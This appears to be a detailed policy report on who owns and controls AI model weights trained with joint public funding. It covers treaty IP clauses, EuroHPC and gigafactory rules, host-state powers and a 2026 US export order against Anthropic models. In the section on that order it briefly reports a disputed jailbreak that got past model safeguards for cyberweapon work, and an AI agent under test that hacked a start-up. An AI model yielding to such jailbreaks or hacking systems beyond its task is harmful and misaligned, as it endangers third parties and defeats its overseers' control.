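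The European Commission's draft would have granted co-financing states access on fair and reasonable terms. The compromise only obliges the two sides to negotiate with that aim. A state could use the access to assess the results and their potential use in defence planning, but not to use them commercially or take ownership. The access would cover a recipient's background IP only where strictly necessary and with the owner's consent. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Simplification* describes the deal as preserving the rights of co-financing states, which overstates a duty to negotiate. States can still bargain for wider rights, preferably before they pay. The amendment completed its passage in November 2026, according to the legislative tracker BILL.

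### The model of A, B and C under all four sets of rules

The CERN column below assumes that the joint laboratory's own staff train the model. The other three columns assume that the company from A trains it under contract. The Defence Fund column also assumes a development project that all three states co-finance under the 2026 rules.

| | CERN | ESA | ITER | European Defence Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
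| Who owns the weights | The joint laboratory | The company | The company or A, depending on A's law and the contract | The company |
| Who may run the model, and for what | Anyone, for anything, if "results" includes weights | A, B and C: free in joint programmes, on favourable terms for public needs, at market price otherwise | A, B and C: free for public research in the project's field, on commercial terms for business in that field | The company; A, B and C may negotiate access in order to assess it |
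| Who may license outsiders | Outsiders already have the weights | The company, while a board of member states monitors transfers | The company, under rules that A, B and C adopt unanimously | The company, subject to A's export rules and to notice before a sale of ownership |
| What C keeps if it leaves | The published weights, like everyone else | Probably no free use in later programmes | Its licences, but it can't give notice for ten years | Very little, as it would have to leave the EU and become an outside state |
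| Who settles disputes | The International Court of Justice, if the Council fails | Arbitrators | A mediator, then nobody unless both sides agree | EU courts for disputes with the Commission; for others, the forum that the companies chose |

CERN's rules give C the most, but they give the same to every state that paid nothing. Only ITER's rules give C a firm right that is reserved for partners and continues after its membership ends. A paid 50 per cent and C paid 20, but none of the four sets of rules gives A more use of the model for its larger share. Only CERN's rules clearly entitle C to a copy of the file.

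### Clauses that would work for weights

The Defence Fund's definition of results is probably the most useful one to copy, because it covers anything the project produces, whether or not it can be legally protected. A treaty that divides "intellectual property rights" might leave out the weights, since they may not qualify for copyright or a patent. The Defence Fund's definition would include them, along with checkpoints, training logs and the settings that failed. ITER's definition is weaker because it covers trade secrets only "in written or otherwise documented form", which excludes anything the engineers remember but haven't documented.

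The Defence Fund's ban on outside restrictions also suits models. Suppose the operator saves money by starting from a model that an American company has published under a licence prohibiting some uses. The finished weights would carry that prohibition, and A, B and C would have paid for a model that a foreign company can restrict. Under the Fund's rule, the operator would have to check the origin of the base model and the datasets before training. The rule binds only the recipients, so it can't stop a foreign government from claiming power over the model.

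When a foreign-controlled company takes part in a project, the regulation also requires a guarantee that results are neither exported nor "accessible from outside" the scheme without approval. Most of the other rules deal with selling or licensing a result, but this one also covers a person abroad who logs in to a server, which is how many people would access a model. A joint project could apply it to every custodian. The project would have to change who gives approval, because under the regulation only the state where the company is based does so. Here that state is A, so B and C would have no say.

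The partners could adopt ITER's licence that survives a member's withdrawal, and its duty to keep a record of every licence and let the other members inspect that record. ESA's rule on replacing an expensive supplier would also help, because the partners could hire another company to run the model if the operator charged B's hospitals too much. That company would need the weights or would have to repeat the training, whereas a space company can rebuild a component from drawings with some help from the original maker. The rule therefore works only if someone other than the operator holds a copy of the weights or can obtain one.

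CERN's charge for new members becomes more important when the result is a finished model. A state that joins a laboratory late must still take part in years of research before it gains much, but one that joins a model project the day after training ends gets everything at once. Each state would therefore prefer to wait for the others to pay. Suppose training cost one billion euros and a fourth state, D, joins afterwards with a 10 per cent share. If D contributed 100 million euros, credited to the others in proportion to their shares, A would get back 50 million, B 30 million and C 20 million. D should pay extra to remove the whole advantage of waiting, because A, B and C took the risk that the run would fail.

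### Clauses that break

ITER's licences rest on the assumption that partners can use an idea once they have permission. A member that leaves may still use the designs, but the reactor stays in France, so the member would have to build its own. Permission to use a model's weights is little use without a copy of the file. With a copy, C would leave with the equivalent of a working reactor, and it could leave as soon as the copy arrived. A ten-year lock-in like ITER's would not solve this, because the model would be obsolete long before then. C's duties of secrecy and security would have to continue after it left, for as long as it kept the file.

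Limits on permitted uses also become hard to apply. Fusion research and space programmes have fairly clear boundaries, but people can use a language model for almost anything. If the treaty replaced "fusion" with "artificial intelligence", C's universities could study the model for free, while a ministry that used it to translate documents might have no right to it. C could also run the same file for its army and for a hospital. A could check how C used the model only if C ran it on the operator's machines, and then the operator might see the ministry's documents.

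Background and results may become impossible to separate during training. An engineer can usually tell which part of a reactor component uses technology the supplier already had. But if the operator further trains a model it had already made with its own money, the new weights are the old ones with small changes throughout. Under ITER's rules, the operator could argue that most of the model is a background trade secret. B and C would then have a free licence to the changes, which are useless alone, and a promise of best efforts for the rest. Before they pay, they should either require training from scratch or obtain a permanent licence to the earlier model.

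ITER publishes its scientific results after "a reasonable period of time" that allows the owner to protect them first. This works for inventions because a patent gives its holder exclusive rights even after publication. Exclusive control of model weights depends on secrecy, so a delay would give the partners a temporary lead and time for safety tests, but they would lose that control once the weights were published.

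CERN's duty to publish is even riskier because it has no exception for dangerous results. A narrower duty to let outside scientists study the model might also carry risk. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, reports that researchers worry that testing a company's model may require copying it, which could spread the model before anyone has tested it adequately.

ITER members may sublicense to companies in their own territory, and only licences to outsiders fall under the unanimously agreed rules. This is a sensible way to help domestic industry when the licensed material is drawings. If a partner state did the same with model weights, 20 local firms could each hold a complete copy, and the weights would be much harder to keep secret, even though the state had broken no rule. A treaty for weights needs to limit the number of copies inside the partner states as well as transfers out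 of them.

The Defence Fund's safeguard against sales is too narrow for a product that the seller can copy and keep. A company need not give notice of an ordinary, non-exclusive licence, even if it includes a full copy of the weights, although A's export controls or secrecy rules might still prevent the transfer. Repayment is also a weak deterrent when the price is high. If the Fund had paid 300 million euros and a foreign buyer offered 800 million for the model, the company could repay the grant and still have 500 million. The 2026 amendment further limits the duty to give notice to sales within three years of the final payment. This time limit matters less for a language model than for a radar, because newer models will probably have overtaken the language model by then.

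The value of a result also affects how willingly states share it. ITER's members agreed to equal licences when nobody could sell fusion power, in an agreement meant to run for 35 years. A frontier model can have paying customers the day training ends. A state might accept equal licences in principle, then resist them once its own company has a lead worth billions.

A lockout would affect C just as quickly. The International Court of Justice usually takes years to decide a case, and ITER's mediation can take three months without producing a binding result. A joint model project would need an arbitrator who can, within days, order the operator to restore C's access while the case continues. It would also need a second copy of the weights in case the operator refuses.

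## Who owns the models trained on Europe's shared supercomputers?

The team that trains a model on a shared European supercomputer usually owns it. EuroHPC is the nearest real counterpart to the cluster of A, B and C. Its rules set out in detail how the machines and computing time are divided, but they contain no general rule on who owns the resulting weights. A developer therefore keeps its model unless a research grant, competition or contract with the computing centre provides otherwise.

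### Dividing the machine and its hours

The basic rules are in Regulation (EU) 2021/1173. EuroHPC buys and owns the largest supercomputers, and the EU budget covers up to half of their purchase and running costs. EuroHPC owns mid-range machines jointly with the states that host them, and the EU pays at most 35 per cent of those costs. Every machine is in an EU member state, where a local computing centre runs it. After at least five years, EuroHPC may sell or scrap a large machine, or transfer it to the centre for its remaining value.

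The EU's share of the computing time matches its share of the cost, and the host states divide the rest among themselves. If states A, B and C hosted a large machine together and the EU paid half, A would get 25 per cent of the hours, B 15 and C 10, assuming they split their half by contribution. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, works much like this. Finland and a group of other states paid for about half of it and share the corresponding hours.

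The EU's hours are open to people from states that paid nothing towards the machine. Researchers and companies can apply from anywhere in the EU or from associated countries, which are non-EU states that take part in EU research programmes. For some older machines, EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories* lists Israel, Tunisia and the United Kingdom among the eligible countries. If the EU paid for half of A's machine, a Tunisian laboratory might train a model there and own it, while C's ministries would have no right to use the model.

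Users must also accept the computing centre's own terms. CINECA, which runs the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy, ties access to a project with an authorised budget and defines intellectual property broadly, to include inventions, designs and domain names (CINECA, 2024). EuroHPC's agreement with each centre must protect users' trade secrets, but the regulation doesn't specify who owns what users create.

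### Free access

Public-sector users pay nothing for the EU's share of computing time. Companies pay nothing if their work is part of an EU-funded research project, and small and medium-sized firms can also get free time for their own private innovation. Independent experts normally judge the applications.

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* offers industry three sizes of award. The smallest gives newcomers access within two working days. The largest lasts up to a year and is for projects that need more than 50,000 processor-hours. That threshold is low for a large language model. EUROPA's 384 processors on JUPITER would reach it in under five and a half days, and training on ten trillion tokens at the speed of EUROPA's trials would take about 2.1 million processor-hours. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) is a separate call for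 scientists that also covers large language models.

In return, users generally promise to acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications, contribute to events that present the results, and submit a final report. None of these duties requires them to give EuroHPC or the host state a copy of the model.

Most users who receive free computing time must also take an "open science approach" to the knowledge they gain. This probably doesn't require them to publish the model. The regulation relies on the open-science rules of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, which require open access to scientific papers and, with exceptions, to research data. A university could probably publish a paper about its training method and keep the weights private if it had a legitimate commercial or security reason. EuroHPC's board may add stricter rules.

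Small and medium-sized firms doing private innovation don't have this duty, so a start-up can train a model using free hours on a public supercomputer, keep the weights secret and sell access to the model.

### Paid access

Companies that use the Union's hours for ordinary commercial purposes pay the market price, and the fees help cover EuroHPC's running costs. Commercial use may take up at most 20 per cent of the Union's hours on any machine. That is 10 per cent of the machine's total hours if the EU paid for half of it, or 7 per cent on a mid-range machine for which the EU paid 35 per cent. A large developer therefore can't buy the whole of a public supercomputer for half a year.

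The regulation is unclear about whether a paying company must publish anything. Its article on open science exempts only small and medium-sized firms, so on a literal reading a large company that paid the full price would have to share what it learned. The preamble limits the duty to users who get their computing time for free, which makes more sense, since few companies would pay market prices if they had to share what they learned. But EU courts don't let a preamble override an article, though they use it to interpret one. A company that pays should ask for an exemption in its contract.

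All of this applies only to the Union's hours. The host states decide how to use their own, subject to EU limits on subsidies, so one machine could produce both open and secret models. State A could give its 25 per cent to universities on condition that they publish their models' weights, while State B could give its 15 per cent to a defence contractor that publishes nothing.

### When Horizon Europe pays for the project

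Horizon Europe's ownership rules apply when it funds the project itself, for example by paying the engineers, but not when it only awards computing time. Under them, as in the Defence Fund, the organisations that produce a result own it, jointly if they can't separate their contributions. Unless they agree otherwise, each joint owner may grant non-exclusive licences to outsiders after giving the others 45 days' notice and fair compensation.

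The funders get much less. EU institutions may use the results free for EU policies, but not commercially. National governments normally have no such right outside civil-security research. *Annex 5 Specific rules* (2022), part of the grant agreement, defines access rights as "Rights to use results or background", so even the European Commission probably could not demand a copy of the weights.

The grant agreement can give the funding body a right to object when the owner of a result wants to sell it, or license it exclusively, to an organisation in a country that is outside the Union and not associated with Horizon Europe. The funding body may object if the deal conflicts with EU interests, normally for up to four years after the project ends. Individual member states can't object on their own.

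Like the Defence Fund's safeguard, the right to object doesn't cover non-exclusive licences. It also doesn't cover open release, and it doesn't clearly cover the sale of the company that owns the weights. In 2024 the American chipmaker AMD bought Silo AI, a Finnish company that had trained language models on LUMI. Silo AI had published those models, so Europe didn't lose access to them, but if the weights had been secret, AMD would have gained control of the only copies.

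Grant holders often find it hard to combine openness with commercial use. ESF's *Guidelines for Addressing Intellectual Property Challenges* (2025) reports recurring disputes and confusion over intellectual property in EU-funded projects, where partners must both practise open science and exploit their results. Partners in a consortium that wants to keep its weights secret would do well to agree on this before applying.

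### Four models from award to licence

The table follows four projects through these rules. The first three have published models, while EUROPA's is still to come.

| Project | Computing award | Who trains the model | Licence | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM | An "extreme scale" award on MareNostrum 5 in Spain | European universities and companies | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use | The general open-science duty |
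| OpenEuroLLM | Hours on several EuroHPC machines | About 20 universities, companies and computing centres | Open | The EU grant was for open-source models |
| TildeOpen | About 2 million processor-hours on LUMI | Tilde, a Latvian company | CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use | An open licence for non-commercial use, or published findings |
| EUROPA | Up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC capacity for a year | A consortium led by Domyn | Open source, according to the Commission | The model must be open |

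EuroLLM's developers used 400 of MareNostrum 5's processors to train a model with 9 billion parameters on four trillion tokens. A Horizon Europe grant paid for part of the work, so the programme's ownership rules applied to what the grant produced. The developers chose a licence that lets anyone run, modify and sell the model. Spain hosts MareNostrum 5 but has no more rights in the published weights than anyone else.

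TildeOpen came out of the Large AI Grand Challenge, an EU competition whose four winning start-ups shared a million euros and eight million computing hours in 2024. According to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, which counts five teams, each winner had to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters within a year, then release it under an open-source licence for non-commercial use "or publish their research findings". A winner could therefore have kept its weights private and published a paper instead. Tilde released its model under a licence that also allows commercial use, which the rules did not require.

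The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, the competition that EUROPA won, is stricter about release. The Commission and EuroHPC launched it in February 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The grant-listing website Granted AI describes its purpose as open models for public authorities, scientists and businesses. The Commission announced in June that EUROPA's model is to cover all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

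Until EUROPA publishes its model, the consortium controls the weights, on machines run by a computing centre. The promise of openness may not cover everything Domyn later builds on the model. If Domyn fine-tunes the published general model for banks, it could probably keep the banking version private, unless the award agreement or the licence forbids it. The public would then have paid for most of the computing behind a private product, although any other company could build on the same published model.

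In all four cases, public bodies influenced how open the models were through the purpose or conditions of an award, rather than by claiming to own them on the grounds that they had paid for the supercomputer.

### What the gigafactory amendment adds

The EU is planning up to seven large data centres called AI gigafactories. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) estimates that each will have more than 100,000 advanced chips, compared with 25,000 in the largest existing type of site, and will cost three to five billion euros. Private companies are to pay for most of this, so the rules on ownership had to change.

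The new *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the EU, 2026) allows the EU to pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, and one or more states must at least match that contribution. A consortium, which may include companies and public bodies, pays the rest of the capital cost and all the running costs. The EU and the states receive computing time in proportion to what they paid.

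The EU can pay in two ways. It can buy part of the equipment, which EuroHPC then owns for at least five years. If the consortium later takes over that part, it compensates the EU with further computing time instead of cash. Alternatively, the EU can promise to buy computing time worth up to 17 per cent of the capital cost and own no equipment.

These options can give the EU quite different amounts of computing time. Suppose the equipment costs three billion euros and running it for five years costs another two billion. The EU's maximum contribution of 510 million would get it 17 per cent of the hours if it bought equipment, but only about 10 per cent if it bought time at a price that covers both costs. The Council's negotiators tied the purchase to the value of the time rather than to a percentage of the hours so that the consortium wouldn't have to pay to run the machine for the Union.

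Only one provision of the amendment regulates the models themselves. It lets the Union give free computing time to European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models". EuroHPC selects the projects through an EU-wide competition, and developers must make the models "widely available" to public authorities, scientists and businesses in Europe. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, launched a month later, fits this description. But the amendment doesn't define an open model. The EU's AI Act treats a model as open source only if the developer publishes its weights under a free licence, and a court might borrow that definition. A developer could argue, though, that free access through a website is enough to make a model widely available.

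The amendment has no rules on who owns or holds any other model trained at a gigafactory, or whether it must be released. Public bodies, small firms and somewhat larger growing companies can get free computing time there, and the article on gigafactories contains no open-science requirement of its own. The hosting agreement between EuroHPC and the consortium must set out who owns and governs the gigafactory, but it does not have to cover the models.

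The amendment also removed wording in the 2021 regulation that required the use of existing EuroHPC machines to focus on civilian applications. This may make it easier for a state to train a military model on a shared machine, though most use must still be for research, public-sector work or innovation by smaller companies.

### Safeguards against outside control

Under the Council of the EU's amendment, the organisation that represents the consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and be controlled by people or companies established there. EuroHPC must restrict or exclude companies from outside its participating states if their involvement would harm the Union's strategic interests or security. Companies from a country that has signed a cooperation agreement can still, in principle, join a consortium and use the machine.

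Each gigafactory also gets a public governance body, with members from the Commission and the states that help pay for that site. The consortium manages the site, but it needs this body's approval to sign a sensitive access agreement with a foreign organisation, change the gigafactory's ultimate owner, move critical assets out of the Union or significantly change the site's purpose.

This body could stop a worrying foreign developer from training a model at the site. It has much less power over a European developer that trains a model there and sells it abroad. The consortium can't move "critical assets" without permission, but that clause is about the gigafactory's own structure and control, and a customer's model doesn't belong to the gigafactory. The argument that the weights are critical assets would be stronger if the consortium had trained the model for itself.

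The Spanish bid for an AI gigafactory includes the government, the Catalan regional government, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and the AI developer Multiverse Computing, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Multiverse was one of the four winners in 2024. The amendment requires extra safeguards against conflicts of interest when a consortium includes a supplier of infrastructure, such as a chip company, but not when it includes a company that develops models. Such a developer could help decide how to run a machine on which its competitors train their models.

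A state's influence over a site depends on how much it contributes. The Union has half the votes on EuroHPC's board. When the board makes decisions related to a site's public governance body, the states divide the other half in proportion to their contributions. If states A, B and C funded a gigafactory in the ratio 50:30:20, A would have 25 per cent of all votes, B 15 and C 10. Decisions need 75 per cent, so the Union and A could pass one without B and C. The states could not outvote the Union, because together they hold only half the votes.

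### The states' objections and the delayed call

All the governments voted for the amendment on 16 January 2026, but ten of them attached a statement of concern: Austria, Czechia, Denmark, France, Germany, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden. In the statement, printed in the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026), they complained that they had to make binding financial commitments within weeks without seeing drafts of the joint purchasing agreement, the call for bids or the hosting agreement. They also asked for time to make sure that the sites meet their technical and security requirements and preferred financing terms.

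The missing hosting agreement matters most for control, because the amendment leaves that agreement to settle ownership of the site, scrutiny by the Union and the conditions of access. The states had agreed to the basic scheme before they could read the agreement, which would settle much of the scheme's substance. They hurried for a financial reason, which the Council of the EU explained in a note of 13 January with the same title: early entry into force would give states more time to use money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, which they had to transfer by the end of August.

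The European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026) announced the call for AI gigafactory bids for the first quarter of 2026, but it opened only on 30 July, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026). Three of the seven sites would be large and four medium-sized, and even the medium-sized ones would have at least three times JUPITER's computing power, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI*. EuroHPC and 18 member states plan to buy computing time together, so the public may own little or none of the equipment.

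As of late November 2026, there was no public sign that EuroHPC had selected a site. Bids were originally due on 12 November. Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December and then to 4 February 2027, while El Derecho gives 30 December for one of the two categories of bids. El Derecho also expects decisions in early 2027, which would be difficult if the February deadline is right.

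Bidders also worry about funding and demand. Only €1 billion of the €5 billion that the EU promised is available so far, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, and the rest depends on a budget that the EU has yet to agree. Industry experts quoted there doubt that enough companies want to train their own models. They estimate that about 30 per cent of demand is for training models and 70 per cent for running them, but the call requires an even split. If they are right, the sites will mostly run models trained elsewhere, and the public funders will have even less influence over who owns those models.

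### What public funders could ask for

EuroHPC's public funders pay for machines or computing time, and whoever uses that time largely controls the resulting model. The main exception in the regulation is the competition for open-frontier models, where the Union provides computing time in exchange for the models being open. Even then, the Union doesn't own the models and has the same access to them as everyone else.

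The Union could ask developers for more without a new law. EuroHPC's board sets the conditions for using the Union's time at gigafactories, so it could probably require a developer to give public authorities a permanent licence, place a copy of the weights with a second custodian, or seek approval before selling a copy abroad. States could attach similar conditions to their own hours. The Union's share would be large enough to make such conditions worthwhile. If it owned 17 per cent of a site with 100,000 chips, it would control the equivalent of 17,000 chips. If these were as fast as JUPITER's and ran with no loss of efficiency, they could process EUROPA's ten trillion tokens in just over five days. Real training would be slower, but the Union wouldn't need the consortium's hours to train a large model.

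Such conditions would apply only to public hours, so a developer that disliked them could rent time from the consortium, which controls about two thirds of the site if the Union and the states pay 17 per cent each. The conditions would therefore work best on developers that can't afford the commercial price. The funders would also have to impose them before training starts, since a developer that already has the weights has little reason to accept new conditions.

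## What can the host state do to the model?

Funders can write conditions into a contract, but a state can override a contract by law. The host state can forbid the operator from sharing the model, demand a copy of it, take over the building or cut off the electricity. Other states may have some of these powers too, because territory is only one of four grounds on which a state can claim authority over a model.

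### Four grounds for authority

| Ground | Which state can use it | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The state where the machines are | The building, its power supply, the people inside and any weights on the disks |
| The operator's nationality | The state where the operator is based | The company's decisions, including those about machines abroad |
| The origin of the chips | The state whose technology is in the processors | Sales, repairs and some uses of the chips, and at one time the models trained on them |
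| The nationality of staff | A state that keeps foreigners away from its technology, or a state that restricts its own citizens | Who may work on the model |

In the project of A, B and C, A can base its claim on both territory and the operator's nationality. If the three states hired an American company to run the cluster, the United States would also have a claim. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires cloud providers subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data they control in response to a valid warrant, even if the servers are abroad.

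An Atlantic Council essay (2026) argues that legal authority over a company gives a state authority over the company's models anywhere in the world. This is roughly true while the company has the only copy. If C has a copy on its own machines, however, A can forbid the operator to help C maintain it but can't stop the copy from working.

The United States has a claim over most large clusters, including JUPITER, because nearly all of them use processors designed by American companies. It can stop American suppliers from delivering spare parts or updating the software for a machine in A, but as far as anyone knows, it can't switch the machine off remotely.

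States can also restrict what their own citizens do abroad. In October 2022 the United States required American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China. It could try something similar with Americans who work for a joint AI project it dislikes.

### Disclosure, seizure, court orders and electricity

A's mildest option is to demand information. In an October 2023 order, President Biden used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report who owned and possessed the weights and how they were protected. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to the Atlantic Council, Chinese developers must register their models with the state before releasing them. Neither rule is a demand for the weights themselves, but police with a search warrant can usually copy the files they find. B and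 C could still use the model after that, but they would no longer know who else had it.

Requisition goes further, because the state takes over property or directs how its owner uses it. A French law of 2023 lets the government requisition people, goods and services to counter a threat to activities essential to the nation. Owners normally get compensation, but money wouldn't give B and C another model quickly.

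A state can also take control of a company without seizing its property. In September 2025 the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law against Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands with a Chinese owner. The economy minister feared that Nexperia's technology would move to China, and the law let him block or reverse the company's decisions. A court in Amsterdam separately suspended the chief executive and put nearly all the shares under independent management. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, European carmakers ran short of chips, and the minister suspended his order in November. A could take control of the operator in the same way. B and C could do little to retaliate unless the project needs something on their territory.

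Private parties can use A's courts too. The Munich rulings on song lyrics show that a rightsholder may be able to get an order against weights on local servers. If the operator went bankrupt, a court in A would appoint an administrator to deal with its assets, who would have to put the creditors ahead of B and C.

A can cut the power or withdraw a permit without any legal claim to the model, citing fire safety, pollution or a shortage of electricity. A 2025 Texas law requires new data centres above a certain size to be able to disconnect during a grid emergency. In July 2026, two members of the US Congress sought a more direct power by introducing an "AI Kill Switch Act" after an OpenAI agent under test hacked a start-up (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026).

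A power cut leaves the weights intact on the disks, so A could restore the service later. But B and C would have no model in the meantime if every copy was on that site.

### The American order of June 2026

The United States used export licensing to cut off two of the most capable models in the world. On 12 June 2026, their developer, Anthropic, received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Claude Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use, and Claude Fable 5, a public version that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity tasks.

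According to Bloomberg, which obtained a copy of the order, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which is known as a deemed export.

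Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the reason. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the government's version, which came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that could make a cyberweapon work. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused.

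Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem, a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process. It also warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would halt almost all new releases.

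Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. According to S&P Global (2026), he told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. The government does not appear to have published that evaluation, so outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate.

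On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. These were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

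Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. Some European lawmakers were already calling the American power a "kill switch".

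### Why lawyers called the order novel

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. BIS can impose this requirement immediately, without consulting the public, through a private notice called an "is informed" letter.

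Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, found little precedent for how Commerce used these provisions. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, or treated answers to remote queries as exports. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had told companies that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Nobody had used the provision on military intelligence, which names particular countries, to require a licence for every foreigner.

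The point about remote access is probably the strongest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that a user who types a question sees only the answer, never the weights or the code. Commerce could reply that users can distil the model by collecting enough answers. The essay responds that experts can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's readable source code from the version a computer runs, but the regulations still don't treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

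Some members of Congress also seem to have thought that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of American technology. The bill had not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Four members of the House asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and the public, as the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology (the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Kessler later confirmed that other agencies had done no review and said that an "is informed" letter didn't need one. His reply answers the question under the regulation on military intelligence, but not clearly under the act.

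Anthropic obeyed Commerce's order the same evening. Eleven days later, on 23 June, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada sued the government. The objections to the order, whatever their merits, came too late to keep the models running. Commerce withdrew the order a week after the lawsuit, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

### The same order against A, B and C

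Suppose A has the same export law as the United States and sends the operator the same letter. Ministries in B and C would immediately lose their network access. Scientists from B and C working at the cluster in A would have to stop using the model their states had paid for, while A's citizens could continue using it.

A joint project could separate users by nationality much more easily than Anthropic could. Anthropic served hundreds of millions of people and knew little about most of them. The operator in A might have a few thousand registered users and know the nationality of each, so it could lock out users from B and C without inconveniencing anyone in A. That would make it easier for A to keep the order in force. The US government had its own reason to settle quickly because, as Rozenshtein points out, a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

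B and C would also have a weaker legal case than Anthropic's customers. The best objection to the June order is that someone who only sends questions never receives the technology. That argument might protect B's ministries, but C's engineers work with the weights directly, and Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case for export control. If A barred those engineers, it could also lose the people best able to fix the problem that worried it. Rozenshtein raised the same risk about Anthropic's foreign researchers.

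The letter of 26 June let foreign employees of Anthropic and of the listed partners return to Mythos 5. If A copied that wording, an engineer from C employed by the operator could go back to work, but a colleague on loan from a university in C could not unless A also listed the university.

A and the operator might also settle without the other funders. Anthropic's promises of 30 June covered future models as well as the two under restriction. If the operator made similar promises to get a restriction lifted, A could gain early access to the next joint model, and B and C would learn about it afterwards. The treaty should therefore forbid the operator from accepting such terms without the consent of all three states.

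If C already has a copy at home, the order can't remove it. The United States claims authority over controlled items even after they leave the country, and requires a licence for a "reexport" from one foreign state to another. Under a law like that, C could keep running its copy but might need A's permission to share it with a fourth state. A couldn't send police into C to enforce this, but it could punish C's companies when they did business in A.

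If A were in the European Union instead, C's engineers could normally keep working there, because EU export law mainly covers technology leaving the Union and has no general equivalent of the deemed export. Most dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, can also move freely between member states. But sending a file outside the Union electronically counts as an export, and a national government may require a licence even for an item that is not on the EU's control list if public security is at stake. If C were outside the Union, A could use that rule to stop the delivery of C's copy.

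### The control on weights that Washington never enforced

The United States once claimed authority over weights made in other countries. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list. The threshold was 10²⁶ calculations in training. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per parameter for every token, so the joint model of A, B and C, if it uses all of its trillion parameters, would have reached the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

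The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) covered weights produced outside the United States if the computing facility, or a major component of it, was subject to American controls on advanced chips. Most large clusters would have met this condition. The rule also covered fine-tuned versions, so it would still have applied if B had adapted the model for its hospitals.

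An exception let organisations based in 18 allied countries and territories receive weights without a licence if they stored them in a secure enough facility. The list included Germany but not Poland. If a joint European project had trained a large enough closed model in Germany, it would have needed American permission to send the weights to the Polish government, even if Poland had helped pay for the training and the United States had not.

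Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, found that the rule legally remained in effect until Commerce completed a formal repeal procedure, though many accounts treat the announcement as the end of the rule. The control on weights was therefore still legally in effect when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, although he relied on other provisions.

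### The rules in force in December 2026

A new American rule removed the control on model weights on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The American control list now has no entry specifically for weights. Anthropic's models are also free of the June order. But BIS can still send another company an "is informed" letter, and Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools" it can use if they don't cooperate voluntarily.

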